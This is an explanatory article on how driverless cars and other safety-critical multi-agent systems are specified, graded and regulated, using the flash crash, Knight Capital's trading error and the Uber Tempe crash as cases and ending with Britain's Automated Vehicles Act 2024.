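# Safety-critical multi-agent systems: how autonomous cars are required to behave correctly

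## What a safety-critical multi-agent system is, and what "correct" means

A safety-critical multi-agent system is a set of machines and people that share an environment and make their own choices, and in which a failure can kill or injure someone. Driverless cars in city traffic are a clear everyday example, and aircraft in shared airspace are an older one. Automated trading is similar in structure, with many programs acting in one market, but its failures cost money. Engineers and regulators need to state what driverless cars must do and must never do, then check whether the cars comply.

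Two driverless cars from different companies meet at a junction without traffic lights. One is waiting to turn left, and the other is approaching from the opposite direction and is about to go straight on. A cyclist is coming up the side street. For a few seconds, each of the three has to watch the others and either go or wait.

### Agents and fleets

An agent is a system or person that perceives its surroundings and chooses its own actions. Both cars at the junction and the cyclist are agents. A traffic light on a fixed timer would not be one, because it perceives nothing.

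Several agents in a shared environment form a multi-agent system when the outcome depends on their combined actions. Suppose the paths of two cars cross. If both go, they may collide. If one goes and the other waits, both get through. If both wait, nobody is hurt, but neither car moves. Whether the first car should go therefore depends on what the second car does. The agents need not cooperate or even communicate. *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues, 2025), a survey of mathematical methods for checking robots, includes systems whose agents act independently as well as those whose agents coordinate.

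Driverless cars form a multi-agent system in two ways. The first car at the junction belongs to a fleet, meaning all the vehicles that run the same driving system under one operator or manufacturer. Because they run the same system, the cars in a fleet share the same strengths and make the same mistakes. In November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles described an incident in which three cars of the American company Waymo entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, as Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Human drivers also misread roadworks, but correcting one driver doesn't correct the others, whereas a software update can reach a whole fleet.

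The same car also shares the road with others unlike it, including other companies' cars, cyclists and everyone else in town. *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* (Li, Fiaschi and colleagues, 2026) reports that as many as 26 companies have permits to test automated vehicles on California's public roads. These companies keep their designs confidential, so the first car's engineers cannot look up how another company's car will behave. They also have no design to look up for a cyclist.

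The fleets are still small compared with the number of human-driven cars, but they are growing fast. Waymo had about 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to DiMauro's *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (2026). In China, Pony AI had 2,768 robotaxis (driverless taxis) on 30 September and was working towards 3,500 by the end of the year, according to its stock-exchange filing, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). By October, Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, had a presence in 30 cities worldwide and, according to Huxiu's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026), had covered more than 390 million kilometres under automated control.

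### Which cars are driverless

Many cars on sale today can steer and brake by themselves for long stretches but are not driverless. The usual terms for the difference come from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which SAE International, an association of engineers, wrote with the International Organization for Standardization. It starts from the driving task, which is all the moment-to-moment work of steering, accelerating, braking, watching for and responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres and signalling. Choosing the destination is not part of the task, so a passenger who types in an address is not driving.

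There are six levels of driving automation. At Level 0, a person does the whole driving task. Levels 1 and 2 are driver support: a Level 1 feature handles either steering or speed, and a Level 2 feature handles both, while a person supervises and does the rest. From Level 3 upward, hardware and software called an automated driving system (ADS) do the whole task while switched on. A Level 3 ADS still needs a person who is ready to take over on request. A Level 4 ADS does not, because it can bring the car to a stable stop when something goes wrong, but it works only under certain conditions. A Level 5 ADS has no such limits. A robotaxi with nobody at the wheel is a Level 4 vehicle.

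The levels describe who is supposed to do which parts of the driving, and a higher level does not mean a safer car. SAE International still considers a person who stops watching the road while cruise control is on to be the driver, though a negligent one. The taxonomy does not specify how well an ADS must drive.

A Level 4 car is limited to its operational design domain, which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions its developers designed the ADS for. One of SAE International's examples is a city centre with a digital boundary around it. Regulators can further restrict where the car may drive. After the Highway 101 incident and another on Highway 280, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, and the company said it would keep testing there with a trained specialist in the car.

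Even inside its domain, a driverless car meets situations that its software cannot resolve, such as a police officer waving traffic the wrong way down a one-way street. A person in an operations centre can then provide remote assistance by sending the car information or advice. The ADS keeps steering and braking, unlike in remote driving, where a distant person takes over the controls.

### Hazard, harm and risk

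Only some failures in a robotaxi endanger people. The payment software is business-critical because its failure damages the organisation that depends on it, in this case through lost fares. The route planner is mission-critical because when it fails, the car does not do its job and the passenger ends up in the wrong place. The braking software is safety-critical because its failure can kill or injure people. A failure's category can depend on the circumstances. A bad route on a quiet street delays somebody by ten minutes, but a route into a road that firefighters have just closed could kill someone.

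Some engineers also use "safety-critical" for systems that risk large economic losses or environmental damage. For cars, the narrower sense is more useful because it separates threats to life from financial risks. Engineering standards build on that separation with integrity levels, which are grades that set how rigorously a team must engineer each function.

In this vocabulary, harm is injury or death, and a hazard is a situation that can lead to it. If the first car turns across the cyclist's path and leaves too little room to stop, that is a hazard even if the cyclist swerves and is unhurt. The dispute over Waymo's freeway driving depended partly on this distinction. Waymo stressed that the incidents near the Highway 101 construction site had involved no injuries or collisions, while the state cited an "imminent hazard to public safety". Both can be right, because a hazard can exist without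 causing harm.

Risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be:

risk = probability of the harm × severity of the harm

Some arithmetic shows why fleet size matters here. Suppose an ADS has one chance in a hundred million of hitting a cyclist each time it crosses a junction. No single passenger would ever have reason to worry about that. But Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day, according to state data in Hubbard (2026), *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. If each ride crosses twenty junctions, the cars make about a million crossings a day, and on average they would hit a cyclist every hundred days. With five times as many rides it would be every twenty days, although the driver has become no worse. (The ride count is real; the collision probability and the twenty junctions are invented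 for the illustration.)

The other factor in the product is severity. A collision that may leave a bruise at walking pace may kill at 50 kilometres an hour, so a slower fleet carries less risk even if it hits just as many people. The formula also depends on an unstated judgement about how many broken wrists count as one death.

### Correctness

Engineers call a system correct when it meets its specification, a statement of what the system must and must not do. A car that waits eight seconds for a cyclist, for example, is neither correct nor incorrect until someone has specified how long it may wait and for whom.

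Specifications vary widely in precision. New United Nations rules require an ADS to drive at least as well as a competent human driver (UN News, 2026). A judge could apply that standard, but a computer cannot, because the standard does not specify details such as how many metres to leave behind a bicycle. Engineers therefore have to translate such standards into formal rules, which are exact statements about distances, speeds and times that a machine can check.

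Computer scientists divide requirements into safety properties and liveness properties. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, for example that the turning car never causes a collision with the cyclist. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, for example that the turning car eventually gets through the junction.

Safety and liveness require different evidence. One collision caused by the car shows that it has broken the safety property, but no number of clean crossings can show that it never will. Azaiez and colleagues quote the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who said in 1969: "Testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs". No wait, however long, can show that the car has broken the liveness property, which only requires it to cross "eventually". A car that has stood at the junction for ten minutes might still move in the eleventh.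 In practice, engineers add a deadline, such as crossing within two minutes of the first adequate gap in traffic, so that they can detect a failure by timing the car.

A specification needs both safety and liveness properties. Without liveness, a car could satisfy every safety property about collisions by never leaving its garage. Liveness alone would permit a car to force its way through every junction. The two cars at the junction could also drive so cautiously that they wait for each other, avoiding a collision but blocking the road until a person steps in. Neither company would discover this by testing its own car on an empty track. Li and colleagues show a similar problem for safety, where designs that each pass a safety test separately can still be unsafe with one another.

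Stopping is not always the safe choice when a car is in doubt. After a serious failure, a Level 4 car must be able to reach what SAE International calls a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. In the best case the car switches on its hazard lights, pulls over to the shoulder, parks and calls for help. But the definition also covers a car that halts in a live traffic lane, which is much less safe than being parked off the road. At the end of March 2026 a number of Apollo Go cars stopped abnormally in Wuhan, and the service suspended paid rides throughout the city. According to Huxiu, some areas reopened after months of corrective work, and in November the cars were undergoing road tests in one of the city's development zones ahead of a staged return.

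A car can also meet its specification and still be dangerous, because the specification was wrong. Suppose the junction has traffic lights, and the car's rules require it to stop if they are dark and wait until a remote assistant confirms that the way is clear. This works well when one light is broken. But in a citywide power cut, hundreds of cars stop at once, the assistants cannot answer them all, and the cars block junctions that ambulances need, even though each car meets its specification. The scenario is plausible, since Paoletto mentions videos of Waymo cars stopping at intersections during a power cut.

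Engineers distinguish verification, which checks the car against its specification, from validation, which checks the specification against what people on the road need. In the imagined power cut, every car would have passed verification, and only validation could have exposed the flaw in the rule.

Whoever writes the specification also has to decide whether a rule refers to what is on the road or to what the car's software has concluded is there. Suppose a rule requires the car to give way to any approaching cyclist, but the software mistakes a cyclist for a pedestrian standing at the kerb, and the car turns. The car has obeyed the rule if it refers to the software's conclusions, but has broken it if it refers to the facts. A rule about the facts protects the cyclist, but no developer can guarantee that a car will always keep it, because sensors and the software that interprets them make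 errors. It is much easier to prove that a car obeys a rule about the software's conclusions, but such a rule does not protect the cyclist from those errors.

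## Why a threat to life demands more than a threat to money

Trading programs and driverless cars fail in similar ways. A program may react to other programs with results that nobody foresaw, or follow its instructions exactly in a situation they do not suit. Yet engineers demand far more of a car's brakes than of the software that sends a firm's orders to the stock exchange. Two failures in financial markets and one road death help explain why.

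### Two failures that cost money

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and then largely recovered within about twenty minutes, in what is now called the flash crash. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the official investigation's account of how it began. A mutual fund company used a program to sell 75,000 E-minis (contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies), worth about $4.1 billion in total. The program was set to sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, with no minimum price and no time limit.

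The program's selling added to the volume, which made it sell even faster. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010) attributes the crash to this loop. High-speed trading programs added more volume by buying contracts and reselling them to one another. About 27,000 contracts changed hands this way within seconds, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. By 2:45 p.m. the fund's program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and the buy orders waiting in the market had fallen to less than 1% of their level that morning. An automatic safeguard at the exchange then halted E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and soon began to climb.

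Some shares fell much further. Some trading firms had left placeholder offers to buy at a penny, never expecting anyone to accept them. When the serious buyers withdrew, automated sell orders were filled at that price. *Examining the Causes and Lessons of the May 6th Market Plunge* (Schapiro, 2010), testimony to the US Senate by the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, reports that one share opened above $40, sold for a penny and closed above $40. Schapiro told the House of Representatives in *Testimony Concerning the Severe Market Disruption on May 6, 2010* (2010) that a person would probably have refused such a sale, whereas automated systems "follow their coded logic regardless of outcome".

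That evening the exchanges agreed to cancel every trade made between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. at a price at least 60% away from the last one before 2:40. The cancellations covered 326 securities. Investors who had sold at half the earlier price did not have their trades cancelled, though FOW reports that more than 98% of the shares traded in those twenty minutes stayed within 10% of their 2:40 price. None of this required the programs to malfunction. Kirilenko and colleagues found that, as prices fell, the high-frequency traders followed the same trading pattern as in the previous three days.

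Knight Capital was an American firm that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The SEC reconstructed the firm's software failure of 1 August 2012 in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). The failure began when a technician installing new code on eight servers missed one. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the switch that had once turned that function on. When customers' orders arrived with the switch set, the seven updated servers handled them properly and the eighth ran the old function.

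That function split a large order into small ones and sent them to the market until it had filled the large order. But in 2005 Knight had moved the part that counted the shares already bought or sold, without retesting the rest. Without a working count, the server kept sending orders. In 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades. Knight's staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which then made the same error.

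Knight lost more than $460 million, above the $440 million it first announced. The Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reports that the loss nearly bankrupted the firm and that the SEC fined it $12 million. Knight had missed some easy chances to prevent the loss. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the old function, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. The SEC also concluded that having a second person check the installation could have prevented the episode.

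### A failure that killed someone

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to the ride-hailing company Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona (KPBS, 2019). The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental automated driving system (ADS), and an Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

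The car was travelling at 44 miles an hour (71 km/h) and was more than 100 metres away when its radar first detected her. The NTSB obtained the system's records of what followed:

| Seconds before impact | Software's classification of Herzberg | Path it predicted for her |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
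| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Stationary and along the next lane by turns |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions, which were the evidence that she was walking across the road. It then treated her as if she had no past movement. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber's design did not account for people who cross outside a crosswalk.

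The software registered an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. To avoid violent manoeuvres in response to false alarms, Uber had programmed the car to hold off braking for one second in an emergency, while the software checked the hazard or the employee took over. The car did not warn the employee when the delay began. After the delay, the software would brake as hard as Uber allowed only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, the car would sound an alert and slow down gradually, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour.

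Most of the opportunity to stop had passed before the much-discussed one-second delay began. By a rough calculation from the NTSB's figures, the car needed about 40 metres to stop from 44 miles an hour, with braking limited to the force and rate of build-up that Uber allowed. It was about 50 metres away when the software first classified her as a bicycle, and about 22 metres away when the software detected the emergency. If the software had correctly predicted her path 2.6 seconds before impact, when it first classified her as a bicycle, the car would still have had room to stop.

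Volvo had built its own emergency braking into the car, and Uber's system switched it off. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 miles an hour in the other three, although the simulation assumed ideal sensors. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told investigators that its later software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

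The NTSB said the probable cause was the employee's failure to watch the road. Fortune reports that she was watching a video on her phone, and less than five months earlier Uber had cut the staff in each test car from two people to one. The NTSB also blamed Uber's inadequate safety culture, Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

### Reversal, consent and profit

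After the flash crash, the exchanges could undo the worst trades and return a $40 share to someone who had sold it for a penny, but nobody could undo Herzberg's death.

Money can make up for a financial loss that cannot be reversed, because money is what the person lost. An investor who loses $10,000 and later receives $10,000 with interest is roughly back where they started. A court-ordered payment can help a dead person's family, but it cannot compensate the victim. One person's financial loss is also often another's gain, whereas nobody gains the years a dead person would have lived. Much of the money Knight lost went to the traders on the other side of its orders, and the SEC noted that the error gave some market participants better prices and others worse ones.

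The two cases also differ in consent. Knight's shareholders had accepted some chance of loss when they invested in a trading firm, and they stood to gain from its automated systems. Herzberg had no stake in Uber's test, and Uber had not asked her. Not everyone exposed to financial loss has consented to it, though. The traders who got bad prices that morning had not chosen Knight's software, and many people with pensions have little idea what is traded on their behalf. Herzberg did take a risk by crossing a dark road outside a crosswalk, in breach of Arizona law. But anyone crossing a road can expect an approaching driver to try to stop, and she could not have known that this car's software had no category for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

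A trading firm can also set its losses against its profits. If a program loses $1 million on one day and earns $10 million over the rest of the year, the owners are ahead, because they bear the loss and receive the profit. In a robotaxi business, the company receives the fares but a stranger may be the one killed, so a profitable year doesn't make up for the death.

Financial failures can kill people indirectly. A market collapse can put people out of work, and unemployment is associated with higher rates of illness and suicide. A payment outage might leave someone unable to buy insulin. These deaths matter as much as any other, but they usually follow a long chain of events in which people can intervene. A government can rescue a bank, or a pharmacist can hand over the medicine and collect the money later. The Tempe crash took less than six seconds, and the only person who could have intervened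 was looking at a phone.

### What a small risk is worth

Many economists would object that engineers always trade lives against money, whether or not they admit it. A robotaxi that never exceeded 15 kilometres an hour would kill almost nobody, but few people would ride in it. Comparing lives with money can also save lives. Suppose one safety measure saves a life for every $2 million spent and another saves a life for every $200 million. Unless a government compares lives with dollars, it cannot notice that spending $200 million on the second measure saves one person when the same money could have saved a hundred.

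Governments compare threats to life and money using the value of a statistical life, which measures how much people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of dying. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $142 to remove a one-in-100,000 chance of death. Together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent, on average, one death among them. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives this figure for analyses that use 2025 as their base year, up from $9.1 million for 2012. Because the figure is based on small risks, we can infer little from it about what anyone would accept in exchange for certain death.

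Consider an invented example. A heat-sensing camera that helps a car detect pedestrians at night costs $400, and a company has 20,000 cars:

cost = 20,000 × $400 = $8 million

If preventing one death is valued at $14.2 million, the cameras are worth buying if they would prevent more than about 0.56 deaths on average over the life of the fleet. Preventing half a death on average would bring a benefit of $7.1 million, which is less than the cameras cost.

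This calculation adds up gains and losses across society, regardless of who gains and who loses. Here the company pays for the cameras, which protect pedestrians. A company that counted only its own money would reach a different answer, because a pedestrian's death would cost it only a lawsuit, a fine or some lost customers. An argument that is reasonable for a regulator can therefore be self-serving when the company creating the risk uses it.

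A famous memo from Ford shows how easily people confuse the two. The memo, which Ford's safety engineers wrote in 1973, estimated the costs and benefits of preventing fuel leaks and fires when cars rolled over. Mother Jones (1977) printed its figures:

benefit = 180 deaths × $200,000 + 180 serious burns × $67,000 + 2,100 vehicles × $700 = $49.5 million

cost = 12.5 million cars and light trucks × $11 = about $137 million

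On these figures, the change was not worth making. The accompanying article, Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977), accused Ford of delaying cheap improvements to the Pinto because a cost-benefit analysis had shown them to be unprofitable. The Pinto was a small car whose fuel tank could catch fire when another car hit it from behind. In popular retellings, Ford calculated that paying for lawsuits would be cheaper than fixing the car.

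The memo contained no such calculation. The law professor Gary Schwartz examined the case in 1991. According to the legal blog Overlawyered's summary of his findings, the memo dealt with rollovers in American cars generally, not rear-end collisions in Pintos, and did not cover lawsuits. Ford had prepared it for the federal road-safety regulator to argue against a proposed rule, and had taken the $200,000 from the regulator's own estimates. So the memo is poor evidence of how Ford decided what to do about the Pinto. It also does not show that the Pinto was safe or that Ford dealt with it promptly.

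The memo's conclusion depends heavily on the value it assigns to a life. All else equal, the benefits would have exceeded the costs at any value above about $690,000 per death. Consumer prices have risen roughly sevenfold since 1973, so the change would cost about $1 billion in today's money. At $14.2 million per death, preventing the 180 deaths alone would be worth nearly $2.6 billion, so the same method would now support the change by a wide margin.

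Companies have reason to be wary of putting such calculations in writing. *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (Viscusi, 2015) discusses similar disputes over risk analyses at Chrysler and General Motors, as well as hindsight bias. Engineers choosing a design compare $11 per car with a tiny risk to each of millions of people, while a jury compares the same $11 with one person who has burned to death. If juries punish the calculation itself, companies may continue to make the trade-off without disclosing it.

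Some trade-offs in a driverless car put people at risk whichever option is chosen. Uber's one-second delay reduced unnecessary hard braking, which can cause a crash if the driver behind fails to stop. According to the NTSB, Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode in the 18 months or so before Herzberg's death, and in 25 of them another vehicle had rear-ended the test car. The NTSB did not attribute those crashes to false alarms, but a car that brakes hard at every false alarm would clearly cause more of them. However, Uber had not adequately assessed the danger of the delay when the alarm was real and the employee was not watching.

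British safety regulators combine cost-benefit analysis with a fixed limit. They generally regard a risk of death above one in 10,000 a year to a member of the public as intolerable, however much it would cost to reduce. Below that limit, whoever creates the risk must keep reducing it until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Regulators still take the value of a life into account, but no profit can justify exposing a person to a risk above the limit. In 2017 a German government commission took a firmer line on imminent crashes, giving human life priority over property (Chen, Chu and colleagues, 2026, *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving*). A car that can avoid a cyclist only by scraping a parked lorry should scrape the lorry, without first estimating the repair bill.

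### How engineers grade a fault

Engineering standards turn these judgements into integrity levels. IEC 61508, a general standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission, covers electronic systems that protect people in places such as chemical plants. It sets four levels, each with a permitted range of dangerous failures. The range depends on whether the function works continuously or frequently, as a speed controller does, or only in rare emergencies, as a shut-off valve does.

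| Integrity level | Continuous or frequent use: dangerous failures per hour | Use at most once a year: chance of failing when needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |

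Each level in the table permits one-tenth as many failures as the level below it. The required level is higher when a failure could do more harm and when there are fewer other protections.

Carmakers use a related standard, ISO 26262, which grades each hazard on three scales. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (injuries that people may not survive). Exposure measures how often the car is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous, from E0 (practically never) to E4 (more than about a tenth of driving time). Controllability runs from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (fewer than 90% of the people involved could avoid the harm). A hazard that scores zero on any scale needs no special safety grade. For other hazards, the standard sets the grade with a lookup table, which gives the same result as adding the three numbers. A total of 7 is grade A, 8 is B, 9 is C and 10 is D, the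 strictest. A hazard with a lower total needs only the company's ordinary quality control.

If the brakes of a robotaxi fail completely at 50 kilometres an hour in a city, the car could kill a pedestrian, so the severity is S3. Robotaxis spend most of their time among other road users, so the exposure is E4. The car has no driver to pull a handbrake or steer towards an empty verge, and a pedestrian may have a second or less to react, so the controllability is C3. The total is 10, which is grade D.

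Now suppose the passenger's screen freezes and the music stops. Passengers use the screen on most rides, so the exposure is again E4, but the fault injures nobody. The severity is therefore S0, and the hazard gets no safety grade. Even if a cautious engineer assumed that a startled passenger might bump their head (S1) and that almost anyone could avoid this (C1), the total would be 6, which requires only ordinary quality control. The company may lose customers over bad screens, but it can decide for itself how much to spend on them. If the screen also carries the button that stops the car in an emergency, the engineer has to grade that function separately.

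Removing the driver changes the controllability scale more than the others. With a person at the wheel, an engineer might rate a partial loss of braking as C2, because most drivers would press harder and steer clear. Without a driver, the same fault is rated C3 and moves up a grade. The Tempe crash shows that having a person in the car does not guarantee control either. Uber treated its employee as the main protection in an emergency, but she was looking down for about a third of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads before the crash.

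For grade D, ISO 26262 sets a target of less than one dangerous hardware failure per 100 million hours. No single car will run for that long, but a fleet may. If 20,000 robotaxis, the number Waymo plans to have by the end of 2027, each drive 12 hours a day, the fleet will run for almost 88 million hours a year. Brakes that only just met the target would fail dangerously somewhere in the fleet nearly once a year. The grade applies to a particular function, while the law sets how safe the whole car has to be.

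Aviation has a stricter target. A failure that would probably destroy a large airliner must have a probability below one in a billion per flight hour, and no single fault may be able to cause it. Regulators derived the number from accident records. Airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's systems caused roughly a tenth of these, or one per ten million hours. Regulators required new aircraft to do no worse. They assumed an aircraft had about a hundred possible catastrophic failures and divided the allowance equally among them, which set the limit for each at one in a billion per hour. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so no manufacturer can confirm the rate through test flights. Engineers instead calculate it from the failure rates of individual parts.

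Financial regulation has nothing like this. The rule that Knight broke requires a firm to have controls "reasonably designed" to manage its risks, and its chief executive to certify them every year, but it sets no maximum number of erroneous orders per hour. A regulator can leave more to a firm's judgement when the firm itself will pay for most of its mistakes.

### Why software has no natural failure rate

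Failure rates work well for parts that wear out. Brake valves crack or corrode at different times, so an engineer can estimate their failure rate by testing a batch and dividing the number of failures by the total hours of use. The engineer can also predict the effect of a backup. If a valve has a one-in-10,000 chance of failing in a given hour, and an independent second valve has the same chance, the chance that both fail in that hour is one in 100 million.

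A programming error is present from the day somebody makes it, since software does not wear out, and it has the same effect whenever the same circumstances arise. Knight broke its old trading function in 2005. The function's observed failure rate was zero for the next seven years because nothing switched it on. On 1 August 2012 it mishandled all 212 orders that reached it. Nobody could have predicted this from the average failure rate before that day. A backup server running the same code would have failed in the same way, and engineers call this a common-cause failure.

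The Tempe crash shows the same difficulty on a road. Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, according to the NTSB. A clean record over those trips would have shown mainly that the cars had rarely encountered a pedestrian crossing there at night.

Engineers can still define a failure rate for software by treating the situations it meets as random. If one trip in 50,000 involves a person crossing in the dark away from a crosswalk, and the software always misjudges that person, it fails once in 50,000 trips. But this rate depends on the street as much as on the software. It would be different outside a bar at closing time, and a software update could change it overnight.

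The main standards therefore require more thorough work at higher grades instead of relying on a failure rate for software. ISO 26262 calls for stricter testing and more independent review at grade D than at grade A. DO-178C, the main standard for aviation software, sets 71 objectives for software whose failure could destroy an aircraft, and 26 for software whose failure would be a minor problem. Meeting all 71 makes serious errors less likely, but nobody can calculate from this that the probability of failure is one in a billion.

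Even this thoroughness would not necessarily have saved Herzberg. The ADS reported no sensor or system failure on the trip, and the car's brakes were in working order. ISO 26262 deals with hazards from malfunctions, and the brakes could have fully met grade D without stopping the car, because the software never commanded hard braking. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design is inadequate for the road. Chen and colleagues cite Koopman and Wagner's earlier argument that ISO 26262 is also a poor fit for neural networks, which learn to recognise pedestrians from examples. An engineer can inspect the line of code that held back Uber's brakes for a second and decide whether it is wrong, but cannot check a neural network's learned values, of which there may be billions, in the same way.

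## How safe a driverless car has to be

Lawmakers have considered six standards for how safe a driverless car must be as a whole. They could require that it never crashes, that it is safer than the average driver, that it is as safe as a careful and competent driver, or that it is as safe as a driver who never causes a crash. They could also require it to be free of unreasonable risk, meaning risk that the law or society will not accept. Or they could require a positive risk balance, meaning that fewer people are harmed overall than would be without driverless cars.

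### One crash under six standards

Imagine a driverless taxi travelling at the speed limit of 30 miles an hour (48 km/h) past a parked ice-cream van. A child runs out from behind the van, 15 metres ahead. The taxi reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes hard, but it is still moving at about 11 miles an hour when it hits the child, who breaks a leg.

Human drivers react more slowly. British courts treat 1.6 seconds as a reasonable reaction time, according to evidence in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a summary of 80 responses to a government call for evidence. An ordinary driver doing 30 miles an hour would cover more than 21 metres in that time and hit the child at full speed. A careful driver knows that children gather around ice-cream vans. If that driver had slowed to 15 miles an hour, the car would have stopped about a metre short of the child, even with a reaction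 time of 1.6 seconds.

| Standard | What it compares | Result for the taxi |
|---|---|---|
| No crashes | The taxi with perfection | Fails |
| Safer than the average driver | The fleet's crash rate with that of all drivers | One crash cannot decide it, though an average driver would have done worse here |
| As safe as a careful and competent driver | The taxi's driving with good human driving | Fails, because a good driver would have slowed down |
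| As safe as a driver who never causes a crash | The taxi's conduct with a definition of fault | Depends on the definition |
| Free of unreasonable risk | The danger with what it would take to remove it | Depends on what the developer could have done |
| Positive risk balance | Total harm with and without the cars | One crash cannot decide it |

No developer could meet a standard of zero crashes, since another driver can always run into a stationary taxi. Comparison with the average driver is a much easier test than it sounds, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or disqualified from driving.

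The fault standard is hard to apply because the result depends on what counts as fault. If a car is at fault only when it breaks a rule that a computer can check, such as a speed limit, the taxi passes. But the legal benchmark for human driving in Britain is the careful and competent driver, as the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions on the safety of automated vehicles* (2026) explains. If fault means driving less carefully than that, the taxi fails because it didn't slow down.

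Under the unreasonable-risk standard, a regulator would ask why the taxi did not slow down. If the developer knew about the problem and could have fixed it with a simple software update, the risk was probably unreasonable, even if the fleet had an excellent safety record overall.

A positive risk balance differs from beating the average driver because it also depends on how much people travel:

total harm = harm per mile × miles travelled

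Driverless cars that are safer than the average driver can still lead to more people getting hurt if people travel more. For example, if the cars do 10% less harm per mile but cheap rides lead people to travel 20% further by car, total harm rises by 8% (0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08).

### Three options for Britain

The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, public bodies that recommend changes to the law, spent four years reviewing the law on driverless cars. Before reporting in January 2022, they asked the public to choose among three safety standards. The commissions ranked these from most to least strict: "as safe as a competent and careful human driver", "as safe as a human driver who does not cause a fault accident", and "overall, safer than the average human driver".

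None of the three standards had majority support. Of 89 responses, 24 favoured the average driver, 22 the competent and careful driver, and 5 the driver who does not cause an accident. The other 38 proposed variations on these or something else.

Developers mostly warned against setting a high standard. Five AI, a British developer, argued that a standard nobody could meet or prove in advance would keep useful cars off the road. The trade body for British carmakers wanted driverless cars to achieve a positive risk balance and avoid unreasonable risks. Others suggested that the cars should be safer than human drivers, by margins from 5% to 75%. Bryan Reimer of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed starting at about 5% and adding another 5% every other year.

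Safety groups and insurers tended to want a stricter standard. Cycling UK suggested that a driverless car should never do anything that would lose a learner points in a driving test. Transport for London, which aims to eliminate deaths and serious injuries from the city's transport by 2041, considered even a competent and careful driver too low a standard.

The Law Commissions saw a difficulty with using the average driver as the standard, because society does not simply accept the deaths that bad drivers cause. Between 2009 and 2018, courts in England and Wales imprisoned 3,214 people for causing death or serious injury by driving. A driverless fleet could be as safe as the average driver overall while occasionally driving as badly as a drunk driver. A regulator would have to treat the resulting crashes as part of the permitted total, and there would be no driver to punish.

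The commissions concluded that how safe the cars had to be was a political choice, which ministers should make. They asked only that the minister publish a standard regulators could measure the cars against, so that the public could be reassured if the cars met it and regulators could act if they did not.

### The Act and the draft principles

Parliament took up much of this advice in the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. The Act requires the transport secretary to write a statement of safety principles. These must aim to make authorised cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make Britain's roads safer than they would be without the cars.

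A fleet could achieve the first aim but not the second. Buses have a much better safety record than cars, so robotaxis that drive as well as a careful person could still make travel more dangerous if most of their passengers would otherwise have taken the bus.

The Act itself barely explains what either aim requires in practice. Under its definition, a car travels "safely" if it travels "to an acceptably safe standard", and the detail is left to the principles. The transport secretary cannot authorise any vehicle under the Act until both Houses of Parliament have approved those principles.

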